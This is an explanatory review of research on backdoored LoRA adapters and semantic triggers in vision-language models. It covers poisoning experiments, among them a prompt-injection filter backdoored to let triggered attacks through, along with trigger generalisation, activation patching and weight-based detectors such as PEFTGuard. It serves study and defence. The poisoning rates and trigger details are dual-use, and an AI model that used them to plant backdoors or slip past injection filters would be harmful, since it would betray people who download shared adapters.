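# Backdoors in fine-tuning adapters and semantic triggers in multimodal models: how they work and how well they are detected

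## Adapters, backdoors and the measures used to study them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Research on backdoors began with complete models. Some of it now covers adapters, which are small files of extra weights that people train on top of a large model and distribute separately. Other work covers models that take images as well as text, where the trigger can be an everyday object in a photograph and need not look like tampering. In both cases, anyone who wants to use a stranger's adapter or model has to decide whether to trust it, usually without knowing what the trigger would be.

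### Fine-tuning and adapters

A developer first trains a large language model on a very wide range of text. The model stores what it learns in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions with good answers, and adjusts the weights for that task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each customised copy is as big as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 GB; a hundred customised copies would need about 35 TB. Full fine-tuning also requires a lot of memory during training. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that fully fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights takes more than 780 GB of graphics memory, which is more than sixteen 48 GB cards can hold.

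Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods freeze the original model, called the base model, and train only a small number of weights. An adapter is the file that holds those weights. A hundred fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 can then share one 350 GB base model and need only a 35 MB adapter each, about 354 GB in all. For Llama-2-7B, a smaller open model from Meta, *LoRATK* (2024) gives a size of about 10 MB for the adapter and 14 GB for the full model. Files that small are easy to publish on platforms such as Hugging Face and easy to try out. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that no institution reviews adapters before other people download them, and that adapter weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour.

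### How LoRA works

The commonest PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a learned correction, so that the matrix in use becomes

W₀ + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns and A is a wide, flat one with r rows. The number r is the rank. For an input x the layer now computes W₀x + BAx, usually with a constant factor on the second term. Training starts with B at zero, so that the adapter has no effect at first, and then changes only A and B.

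A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B (4096 × 16) and A (16 × 4096) together hold 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of the full matrix. An adapter contains one such pair for each adapted matrix. In a model with 32 layers and four adapted matrices of this size per layer, the adapter would have 128 pairs and hold 16.8 million numbers in total, as many as one of the original matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which move information between words. Dettmers and colleagues found that they had to put adapters on all the linear layers to match full fine-tuning, so an adapter may also cover the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately.

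The rank limits what the correction can do. A reduces the 4096 numbers of the input to 16, and B maps those 16 back to 4096 outputs, so the correction depends on only 16 measurements of the input. This limit gives little reason to expect protection against backdoors, although Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, suspects that people assume it does protect against them. Even at rank 1, the correction measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction, and the nonlinear steps elsewhere in the network can make the resulting effect close to an on-off switch.

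A user can keep the adapter separate or add BA to W₀ permanently. The merged model runs as fast as the base model, but anyone who wants to examine the adapter then needs the original W₀ to subtract from the merged weights.

Four variants of LoRA come up in studies of backdoored adapters:

- QLoRA stores the frozen base model at 4 bits per weight and trains a 16-bit LoRA adapter on top of it, which let Dettmers and colleagues fine-tune the 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB card.
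- DoRA, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, splits each weight matrix into magnitudes and directions, learns the magnitudes outright and uses LoRA for the directions.
- LoRA+ trains B at a higher learning rate than A; Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *LoRA+*, argue that equal rates waste effort in wide networks.
- AdaLoRA starts with a budget of rank for the whole model and, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, describe, gives more of it to the matrices that matter most for the task.

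QLoRA and LoRA+ adapter files have the same layout as plain LoRA files, with two factors, A and B, for each adapted weight matrix. DoRA adds a vector of magnitudes. AdaLoRA uses three factors instead of two, and its ranks can differ between matrices. A detector that classifies adapters by their weights has to handle these differences.

### What counts as a backdoor

The idea dates from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which planted backdoors in image classifiers. One classifier labelled handwritten digits correctly unless a small "x" appeared in the corner of the image. Another classified stop signs with a yellow Post-it note on them as speed-limit signs.

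Their definition has two conditions. The model must reach whatever accuracy the user demands on the user's own test data. And there is a function P that returns 1 if an input has the attacker's secret property and 0 if it does not; whenever P(x) = 1, the model's output differs from that of an honestly trained model. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, write the same thing for language models as a function with two cases:

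- f(x) = the normal output, if x does not contain the trigger
- f(x) = the attacker's output, if x contains the trigger

Real models satisfy this only approximately, so researchers use rates. The early experiments used visible marks for P, but the 2017 definition allows any property the network can compute, such as "the picture contains an umbrella".

A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker puts in a model on purpose, knowing in advance what will trigger it. Researchers have long known that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also make a classifier fail when nobody has tampered with it, and Gu and colleagues compare these failures to bugs.

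A backdoor in a classifier produces a wrong label, but a backdoor in a model that writes free text can produce more kinds of output. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, covers five: a fixed refusal, a normal answer with unwanted text at the end, compliance with harmful requests, the replacement of one concept by another, and a description of a different image chosen by the attacker.

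### Models that take images and text

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. A connector, often just one or two small layers, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes these vectors together with the user's text and writes the answer. Llama 3.2 Vision, which *LangVision-LoRA-NAS* (2025) uses, instead passes the image to the language model through cross-attention layers.

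Engineers can attach LoRA to any of these parts. *BackdoorVLM* compares LoRA on the language model and connector with LoRA on the whole model. Engineers often keep the image encoder frozen, and some evidence suggests that this does not reduce accuracy. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between adapting only the language model and adapting both it and the encoder. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) proposes a narrower adapter that acts only on the vectors that come from the image and does nothing when there is no image.

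The position of an adapter affects what a backdoor inside it can respond to. An adapter that receives its input from a frozen encoder can respond only to information the encoder already passes on. This will generally include a common object such as a bus, but may not include a faint pattern of pixels. If an adapter does nothing without an image, tests that use only text can't detect a backdoor in it.

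### Two ways for a backdoor to get in

Studies of backdoored adapters mostly assume a malicious publisher who trains an adapter for some useful task, plants a backdoor in it and uploads it with a reassuring description. According to Lelle, such a publisher controls the training data, the training procedure and all testing before release. The publisher cannot alter the base model, because users can check its files against a published hash (a short code that changes if the file changes), and cannot alter the software that later runs the adapter.

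Alternatively, an attacker can poison data that an honest trainer then uses. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that assembles its training set from many outside sources, one of which has secretly added examples that pair a trigger with the attacker's answer. The attacker can influence only part of the data and does not know which model the company will train. The company may then publish the trained model in good faith.

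The defender's position is quite different in these two settings.

| What the defender has | Someone who downloads an adapter | Honest trainer with outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | Yes | Yes |
| Base model | Usually | Yes |
| Ability to run test inputs | Yes, with the base model | Yes |
| Training examples | No | Yes, but with no sign of which are poisoned |
| Control of the training | No | Yes |
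| Knowledge of the trigger | No | No |

Studies differ in the resources they assume a person who downloads an adapter has. Lelle assumes the adapter, the base model, knowledge of the adapter's stated task, unlimited test inputs and perhaps a clean adapter for comparison. Sun and colleagues assume only the adapter's weights and do not require the defender to know the task. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) relies on a trusted base model and compares the model's internal features with and without the adapter. That comparison would be much less useful if the base model itself had a backdoor. Unlike a downloader, an honest trainer can search the training data for odd examples or retrain without a doubtful source. Once the trainer has published the adapter, though, its users are no better able to defend themselves than the victims of a malicious publisher.

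The amount of poisoned data matters in both settings. Papers report it as a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's answer, but they do not all divide by the same total. If 50 poisoned examples are added to 1,000 clean ones, the rate is 4.8% when divided by the whole set, but 5% when divided by the clean examples only.

### Kinds of trigger

A pixel-patch trigger is a block of pixels that looks the same in every image that carries it and is unrelated to what the image shows. An example is a small white square in one corner of a beach photograph. A person who sees the square may well wonder why it is there.

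Semantic triggers depend on what the input means. A semantically aligned trigger also fits its surroundings, such as a red umbrella over the table in a photograph of a picnic, so the image looks ordinary. Different photographs can show different red umbrellas, at different angles and sizes, and therefore have no particular set of pixels in common.

A mismatch trigger is a disagreement between an image and its text. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the image shows a white curtain and its text contains the word "red". The same word has no effect in a text about a bus that really is red. The curtain image and the word are each harmless, so a person who checked all the images and all the texts separately would find nothing. In terms of the 2017 definition, P has to depend on both the image and the text.

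These categories can overlap. A Post-it note on a stop sign is both a yellow square and a real object that people sometimes stick on things, and it takes experiments to find out which of these the network has learned to detect. Semantic triggers can also activate a backdoor by accident, because they occur in ordinary inputs. Zhong and colleagues mention children who call every tablet an iPad, and colour-blind users who name the wrong colour. An attacker therefore gains a trigger that nobody finds strange, but risks having an innocent user discover the backdoor by chance.

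### Measuring backdoors and detectors

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that a model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Suppose an adapter sorts messages into "safe" and "unsafe", and its trigger makes it answer "safe". If it sorts 190 of 200 ordinary messages correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. If testers then add the trigger to 60 unsafe messages and the adapter calls 54 of them safe, its attack success rate is 90%. The second test uses only unsafe messages, as Lelle's does, because a "safe" answer to a safe message wouldn't show that the trigger had worked.

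High clean accuracy is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, because a successful backdoor preserves it by definition. Measuring clean accuracy takes extra care when the trigger is semantic, because ordinary test images may contain the trigger. If the trigger is an umbrella, for example, testers have to remove photographs with umbrellas from the clean test set.

An attack success rate should also be compared with a baseline, which is how often the attacker's output appears without the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* reports this baseline, and it can be far from zero. When the attacker's output is compliance with a harmful request, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, produces it 35.6% of the time even without a backdoor.

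Detectors need other measures. Most give each adapter a suspicion score, and the user picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of clean adapters that set off the alarm. Imagine nine adapters with these scores:

| Adapters | Scores |
|---|---|
| Backdoored (4) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Clean (5) | 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four backdoored adapters and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, so the false positive rate is 20%. A threshold of 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to zero but catches only two backdoored adapters. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC in some papers) summarizes the scores without a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here,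 and the backdoored adapter scores higher in 17, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks adapters, so it can hide a threshold that no longer works. Suppose the same detector is used on adapters for another base model, and every score is 0.5 higher. The AUROC is still 0.85, but the old threshold of 0.5 now flags all nine adapters. A user without clean adapters for the new model has no obvious way to find a better threshold.

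False positives also matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a platform has 10,000 adapters, 10 of them with backdoors, and a detector catches nine of the ten with a false positive rate of 1%. About 100 of its 109 alarms will be false. Tests therefore need enough clean adapters to estimate the false positive rate precisely. If a detector raises no false alarms on five clean adapters, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With a hundred clean adapters, the upper limit falls to about 3%, which would still mean about 300 false alarms on that platform.

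## Controlled experiments on how backdoors form in language-model adapters

Researchers can find out what a backdoor needs to form by training many adapters and changing one thing at a time. Lelle did this for LoRA in a single-author preprint from May 2026, varying the amount of poisoned data, the base model, the rank and the trigger.

Most of the adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, into a filter for prompt injections, which are messages that try to make an AI system ignore its instructions. The filter labels each message "injection" or "benign". The backdoored versions are trained to answer "benign" when a message contains the trigger, a short phrase that cites a numbered technical standard. An application that relied on the filter would therefore let through any attack that contained the phrase. The clean training set has 546 examples. Lelle measured attack success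 on 60 injections, so each one accounts for 1.7 percentage points.

### The amount of poisoned data

Lelle first trained one adapter at each of six poisoning levels. Attack success was between 0% and 1.7% with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples, no higher than for an adapter trained on clean data, but reached 100% with 25 or 50. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.8% and 97.4% throughout and was 95.7% at 25 examples.

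The preprint reports that 25 examples make up 4.2% of the training data, but 25 is 4.6% of the 546 clean examples and 4.4% of the whole set. The 4.2% figure matches 23 examples out of 546.

The rise in attack success from almost nothing to 100% was more gradual than it first looked. Lelle trained 30 more adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, three at each count with different random seeds. Average attack success was 31% at 15 examples, 56% at 19 and 92% at 23. In the middle of this range, adapters trained with the same number of poisoned examples could differ a lot. At 22 examples, the standard deviation was 22 points, and the average, 69%, was lower than at 20 or 21.

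Lelle attributes this variation to which injections happened to be chosen for poisoning. That may be right, but the same seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the experiment can't separate the three effects. An attacker who poisons a few examples may end up with a backdoor that works half the time, or with none at all. This complicates tests of detectors, because testers have to decide whether an adapter counts as backdoored when its training data were poisoned but the trigger does nothing.

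A larger model needed less poisoned data. Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, from the same family, with these results:

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5B | Attack success, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% (one adapter) | 6% |
| 5 | 0% (one adapter) | 26% |
| 7 | Not tested | 66% |
| 10 | 2% (one adapter) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% (one adapter) |
| 25 | 100% (one adapter) | 100% (one adapter) |

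Entries without a note are averages of three adapters. The preprint's summary gives 58% attack success for the 7B model at five examples, but that is the best of three adapters; the other two reached 3% and 15%. Even so, with 10 examples the 7B model reached 85%, while the 1.5B model showed no backdoor. The 7B model also had slightly higher clean accuracy.

Two sizes from one family are not enough to establish a rule about scale. Lelle also tried Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta, with 25 poisoned examples. One of three adapters reached only about 30%, and the other two were much higher. These measurements were a little unstable, since two evaluations of the same adapter gave 72% and 90%. All three base models are far smaller than the strongest current ones. If the trend from 1.5B to 7B continued, larger models would be easier to backdoor, but these data can't establish that.

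### The effect of rank

To test whether a low rank protects against backdoors, Lelle compared adapters of three ranks, each trained on the 1.5B model with 25 poisoned examples. The three rank-8 adapters averaged 52.8% attack success, ranging from 51.7% to 55.0%. The single rank-16 adapter and all three rank-32 adapters reached 100%.

Lowering the rank to 8 weakened the backdoor about as much as cutting the poisoned examples to 18 or 19 would have at rank 16. It didn't visibly hurt performance on the real task, since clean accuracy was 96.3% at rank 8 and 95.4% at rank 32. This gives platforms only a limited reason to favor low ranks, because a malicious publisher chooses the rank and the filter still missed half of all triggered attacks at rank 8. Lelle tested rank 8 only with 0 and 25 poisoned examples, so it isn't known whether a few more would have raised the attack success rate to 100%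 there too. A low rank may limit what a backdoor can do, or it may only increase the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs.

### What the adapters responded to

An adapter trained on one exact phrase may also respond to similar phrases. Lelle expected the adapters to learn the trigger's general form, a citation of some authority followed by a section number, because that seemed a compact thing for a low-rank correction to encode. To check, Lelle put 42 phrases in front of the test injections and counted how often each made the filter answer "benign".

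The results did not fit that expectation. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other documents from the same series of standards worked 96% of the time, and 90% of the time even without a section number. Citations of other organisations' standards, written in the same form with section numbers, worked only 17% of the time. Random rare phrases worked 3% of the time. The adapter was responding mainly to the abbreviation that names the series. In the terms of the 2017 definition of a backdoor, the attacker's secret property P had widened from one phrase to a whole family of phrases that share a token. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit.)

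This widening increased with the number of poisoned examples. With 20, the exact phrase triggered the backdoor 53% of the time and new citations from the series did so 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the adapter first memorises something close to the literal phrase, then shifts to the simpler feature as poisoned examples are added. This remains a guess, because the experiments tested only one adapter at each level and did not follow any adapter through its training.

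With the other base model, Llama, the backdoor depended on a different part of the same phrase. In the two Llama adapters with strong backdoors, it was the short, common word at the start. Phrases that began with the same letters triggered the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, and all other phrases 6% to 10%. A version of the trigger in capitals almost never worked. Lelle had included a meaningless phrase as a control that should have had no effect, but it worked 85% to 90% of the time, apparently because its long first word begins with the same letters and Llama's tokenizer splits them off as the same token.

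A second trigger, tested on Qwen 1.5B, produced a backdoor that does not seem to have depended on any single token. The trigger was about twice as long as the first, used mostly ordinary English words and claimed that someone had authorised the request. With 25 poisoned examples, three adapters reached attack success rates of 67%, 82% and 90%. In the adapter that reached 82%, changing one word of the phrase lowered the rate only to 78%, but putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Phrases outside the trigger's family almost never worked in any of the three adapters.

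Lelle proposes that training compresses a trigger onto a rare token if there is one and otherwise relies on several tokens together. The Llama result fits this explanation poorly, because that adapter responded to a common token instead of the rare one. The two triggers also differ in length, vocabulary and subject, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Lelle acknowledges that the choice of token is unexplained.

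A defender who tests a suspect adapter with a variety of citations might catch the first backdoor on Qwen but would miss the second. Knowing the attacker's phrase and guessing which part of it matters would not be enough either, because that depended on the base model. Lelle's own behavioural detector also works by trying out phrases, so it needs some that are close enough to the trigger.

### Where the backdoor acts in the network

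Each layer of these models has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP has three weight matrices. The gate and up matrices each expand a token's representation, and the block multiplies the two results together. The down matrix compresses the product, and the layer adds the result to the representation it passes to later layers. Lelle's adapters contain a LoRA correction for each of these three matrices and for four attention matrices.

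One way to look for the backdoor is to compare the size of these corrections in clean and backdoored adapters. On Qwen 1.5B, poisoning made the corrections in the MLP block 1.9% to 2.9% larger on average and those in the attention block only 0.4% to 1.4% larger. The gate matrix grew most and the down matrix least of the three. An earlier version of the preprint concluded that the backdoor ran through the gate matrix. (Lelle's weight-based detector uses the same kind of measurement.)

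But a correction can grow without having anything to do with the trigger's effect. To test for cause, Lelle used a method called activation patching. The steps were:

1. Run a clean adapter on 30 injections that contain the trigger, and save the outputs of one kind of matrix, such as the gate matrix, in four neighbouring layers.
2. Run a backdoored adapter on the same 30 messages, but replace its outputs at those places with the saved ones.
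3. Count how often the backdoored adapter still answers "benign".
4. Repeat for all 25 sets of four neighbouring layers in the 28-layer model.

If the backdoor depends on the outputs the experimenter replaced, the attack should succeed less often. Without any replacement, it succeeded on 22 of the 30 messages (73%).

| Matrix whose outputs Lelle replaced | Lowest attack success | Layers where it was lowest | Sets of layers that brought it below 30% |
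|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 46.7% | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |
| Gate (MLP) | 10.0% | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| Down (MLP) | 3.3% | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |

Replacing the down matrix's outputs in layers 18 to 21 left only one of 30 attacks successful. The down matrix therefore had the largest effect in the MLP block, although it grew the least, and Lelle withdrew the earlier conclusion about the gate matrix.

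One would expect the down matrix to come first because its output is the output of the whole MLP block. Replacing that output also removes whatever the gate and up matrices contributed, wherever in the block the poisoned weights are. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the backdoor's effect passes through the MLP blocks in the later-middle part of the network, but weak evidence that the backdoor is stored in the down matrix's own correction.

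The evidence against attention is also weaker. Lelle treats the value matrix as having no part in the backdoor, but replacing its outputs in the most sensitive layers lowered successful attacks from 22 to 14. The attention block's output matrix would be a fairer comparison with the down matrix, but Lelle did not patch it. The experiment also compares only one clean adapter with one backdoored one. The backdoored adapter had succeeded on all 60 injections in the full set, but its starting point in this experiment was 22 out of 30 (73%). Lelle attributes the drop partly to the smaller sample, but such an adapter should rarely fail on eight of 30 similar messages, so some other difference in the set-up seems likely.

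*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that backdoors depend heavily on the MLP (feed-forward) blocks. It reports an experiment on a Llama-2-7B adapter for mathematics problems, with a backdoor that inserted a company's name into 92.5% of answers on a certain subject. Deleting the adapter's MLP corrections lowered that rate to 35% without making the adapter worse at mathematics. Deleting any one kind of attention correction left the rate at 75% or more. The MLP part contains more weights than any single attention matrix, so deleting it is a bigger intervention. Still, the result points to the same part of the network with a different model, backdoor and method.

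Lelle tested only one task, with two possible answers and a small data set. A backdoor that makes a model write a whole paragraph of the attacker's choosing might need more poisoned data or depend on different layers. Lelle also did not vary the length of training or which matrices receive a correction.

### Backdoors that survive when users combine adapters

People often load two adapters into the same base model, for example one for mathematics and one for programming. In a 2024 paper, an early version of *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues tested whether the second adapter disturbs a backdoor in the first. They used two kinds of backdoor. One inserts a company's name, as above. The other makes the model write negatively about a politician, which they measured by having GPT-3.5 rate how positive the answers were from 0 to 100.

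| Adapter with the backdoor | Name inserted, alone | Name inserted, combined with a clean adapter | Positivity, alone | Positivity, combined with a clean adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.5% | 80% | 32 | 45 |
| Programming | 85% | 55% | 30 | 60 |

Two clean adapters combined gave a positivity score of 78 and never inserted the name. All four backdoors survived the combination but were weaker. The combined models stayed better at mathematics and programming than the base model, so users would have had no obvious reason to suspect them.

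The figures in the table come from the paper's results for combined adapters. The paper's text quotes different figures at this point (90% and 51), which belong to another experiment. All the insertion rates in the paper are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test had about 40 questions. If so, the fall from 92.5% to 80% amounts to five answers and could easily be due to chance. The fall from 85% to 55% is probably real. It is unclear why the programming adapter's backdoor weakened more.

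Moving an adapter to a related base model had a similar effect. The experimenters applied adapters made for Llama-2 to Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and harmless. The mathematics adapter still inserted the name 60% of the time. The programming adapter did so only 15% of the time, but it was also no longer useful for programming on that model.

They also tried combining adapters as a defence. They trained an adapter on harmless answers to questions that contained the trigger, then added it to the backdoored mathematics adapter. This reduced name insertion from 92.5% to 75%, and doubling the defensive adapter's training data reduced it further but did not eliminate it. This defence works only if the defender already knows the trigger.

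The later version, *LoRATK*, published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025 (a computational linguistics conference), extended the experiments to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and covered eight tests of common-sense reasoning, medical questions and programming. It reports that combined adapters kept both their useful skills and their backdoors to a reasonable degree. An existing method that adds adapters to make a model's output less toxic did not remove the backdoors.

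### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Adding a clean adapter may fail to remove a backdoor for a more general reason. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) studied an honest user training a LoRA adapter on clean data when the base model already has a backdoor. A published hash does not protect against this, because it proves only that the base model has not changed since publication.

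The comparison covers three models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA), three text-classification tasks and two triggers. After clean LoRA training, attack success was still between 84% and 100%. After full fine-tuning on the same data, it ranged from 9% to 100%. Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more than LoRA did on two of the tasks, except in one LLaMA model, where both methods left it almost intact. On the third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, full fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor every time.

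Luong and Chen argue that the adapter's correction is too weak and points in the wrong directions, whereas earlier researchers mostly blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen's account uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The largest is the most it can stretch any input.

They analyse a single layer that gives each possible label a score. With LoRA, its weights are W₀ + sBA, where s is the constant factor on the correction. Take an input with the trigger, and let m be the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label. The backdoor works if m is negative. Write σ₀ for the largest singular value of W₀ and σ₁ for that of BA. Leaving out a constant that multiplies every term, there are three contributions to m:

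- The base model's backdoor contributes −bσ₀, where b is between 0 and 1 and measures the backdoor's strength.
- The correction favours the right label on the ordinary version of the input by at least scσ₁, where c measures how well BA has learned the clean task.
- The presence of the trigger can reduce the correction's contribution by at most stσ₁, where t measures how sensitive BA is to the trigger.

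So m is at least −bσ₀ + s(c − t)σ₁. If c is greater than t, this is positive, and the model gives the right answer despite the trigger, whenever

s > (b / (c − t)) × (σ₀ / σ₁)

If the base weights are 20 times as strong as the correction, and b = 0.5, c = 0.4 and t = 0.15, then s has to be above 40, but engineers usually set s to about 1 or 2.

This condition depends on the ratio of the two strengths and the gap between c and t, not on the rank. Luong and Chen found both to be unfavourable. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the correction was far below that of the base weights in every layer they measured. The base models could already do much of the task before fine-tuning (one BERT model classified 86% of customer reviews correctly), which left the adapter little to learn and kept c small. The corrections also overlapped slightly with the strongest directions of the base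 weights, which may include those the trigger uses.

The published proof assumes that the backdoor's pull is at least bσ₀, but the argument requires it to be at most bσ₀. Reading b as the exact strength for the input in question fixes this. More importantly, the condition guarantees that the backdoor fails when s is large enough, but not that it survives when s is smaller. The evidence for survival comes from experiments. When the two researchers increased s in a trained LLaMA adapter, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as the theory suggests. At s = 128 clean accuracy fell too, so increasing s alone is not a usable repair.

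They then changed LoRA training to make c larger, t smaller and the final correction stronger. On BERT, with a rare word as the trigger and a film-review task, this cut attack success from 99.7% to 7.5% with no loss of accuracy. With a whole sentence as the trigger, attack success on the grammar task was still 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa. The results for the new method are the best of several runs, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

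Testing each change separately supports some parts of the theory better than others. Randomly switching off some base weights during training, which forces the adapter to learn more of the clean task, helped a great deal by itself in most cases. The penalty meant to reduce overlap with the base weights did little against the sentence trigger, leaving attack success at 94% and 98% in the two models tested. Luong and Chen varied rank in their own method but not in ordinary LoRA, so their case against the older explanation is mostly theoretical.

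Together with Lelle's measurements, the theory suggests that backdoors are easier to plant than to remove through clean training. Poisoning enlarged the corrections in Lelle's Qwen 1.5B adapters by less than 3% on average, yet the backdoors worked. A small change is enough because the poisoned examples contain the trigger, so training can act on it directly. Clean examples don't contain it, so clean training can only overpower the backdoor indirectly, and a typical LoRA correction is too weak for that. This would be a reason not to trust further clean training to remove a backdoor from a downloaded adapter. But Luong and Chen tested only backdoors in base models, and an adapter's own weights are much easier to overwrite than a frozen base model's.

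## Detectors that read an adapter's weights: design and results on familiar attacks

Poisoned training data change an adapter's weights, so a detector might recognise a backdoor from the weights alone. A platform could then check thousands of adapters without running them or guessing the trigger. Some detectors feed the changes an adapter makes to the base model's weights into a neural network, while others reduce these changes to a few summary statistics. Both approaches have classified almost all test adapters correctly when the backdoors were of the same kinds as those in the adapters used to train the detector.

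### Why a backdoor might leave a trace

Many backdoors follow a simple rule of giving a fixed answer when the trigger is present. A rank-1 correction, which has only one nonzero singular value, can be enough to implement such a rule. A useful skill, such as answering questions about a text, presumably needs many directions. If the backdoor is strong enough, one singular value of the adapter's correction may therefore be noticeably larger than the others.

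Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use two statistics to look for this pattern. Let σ₁ to σᵣ be the singular values of a correction of rank r, from largest to smallest, and let pⱼ be the share of each in their total, so that pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are:

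- concentration = p₁
- entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ)

Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal and falls to zero when one singular value accounts for the whole total. Two invented corrections of rank 4 show the difference:

| Singular values | Shares | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

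The highest possible entropy for four singular values is ln 4, or about 1.39. The correction with values 4, 3, 2 and 1 has an entropy not far below that, while the one dominated by the value 9 is nearly a rank-1 matrix. Both statistics depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so doubling every value would change neither.

There is some evidence that backdoors do occupy a few strong directions. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtracted base models' weights from those of their fine-tuned versions and found that the strongest singular directions of the difference often matched newly learned behaviours. They took the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer and watched for unusual activity along them while the model ran. In nine set-ups, including LoRA models, the method caught 93% to 100% of inputs with a trigger and raised false alarms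 on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

But a backdoor can have its own direction without dominating the correction. In the model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined most closely, the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning also produces strong directions. The same method found directions for emoji use and mathematical problem solving in widely used chat models, so a strong direction is not by itself a sign of tampering.

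Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested whether the strongest direction was related to the attacker's output. Their backdoors made Llama-3.2-3B write a fixed word, which is about the easiest case for this test. They translated the strongest direction of one attention correction into a ranked list of 20 vocabulary items and recorded the rank of the attacker's word, counting it as 21 if it was absent. The average rank was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 at a poisoning rate of 1%, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. The word moved up the list with heavier poisoning, but at 1% it was nearly always missing.

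The same paper cites Luong and Chen for the idea that simple trigger-to-response rules dominate an adapter's correction. Their work gives this idea little support, because they studied clean LoRA training on base models that already had backdoors and did not measure how poisoned data change an adapter.

### How PEFTGuard works

Sun and colleagues presented their detector, PEFTGuard, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. It does not assume that backdoors have any particular shape. Instead, a neural network learns the difference between clean and backdoored adapters from labelled examples. The procedure is as follows:

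1. Train many adapters on random samples of a data set, some with poisoned examples and some without.
2. In every layer of each adapter, multiply B by A to rebuild the full corrections to the query and value matrices, which are two of the four matrices in an attention block.
3. Stack the rebuilt corrections from all the layers into one large array.
4. Pass the array through a convolutional layer, which picks up local patterns and shrinks the array, and then through ordinary neural-network layers that answer "clean" or "backdoored".
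5. Adjust the network until its answers match the labels, then use it on new adapters.

Multiplying B by A lets a detector handle adapters of different ranks, because the product always has the shape of the original weight matrix, while the shapes of B and A depend on the rank. It also removes an ambiguity, since many pairs of factors have the same product and therefore the same effect on the model.

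The drawback is that the input is very large. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the array contains 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A rank-256 adapter for the same matrices stores one-eighth as many numbers in its factors. Without the convolutional layer to shrink the array, the next layer of the network would be impractically large.

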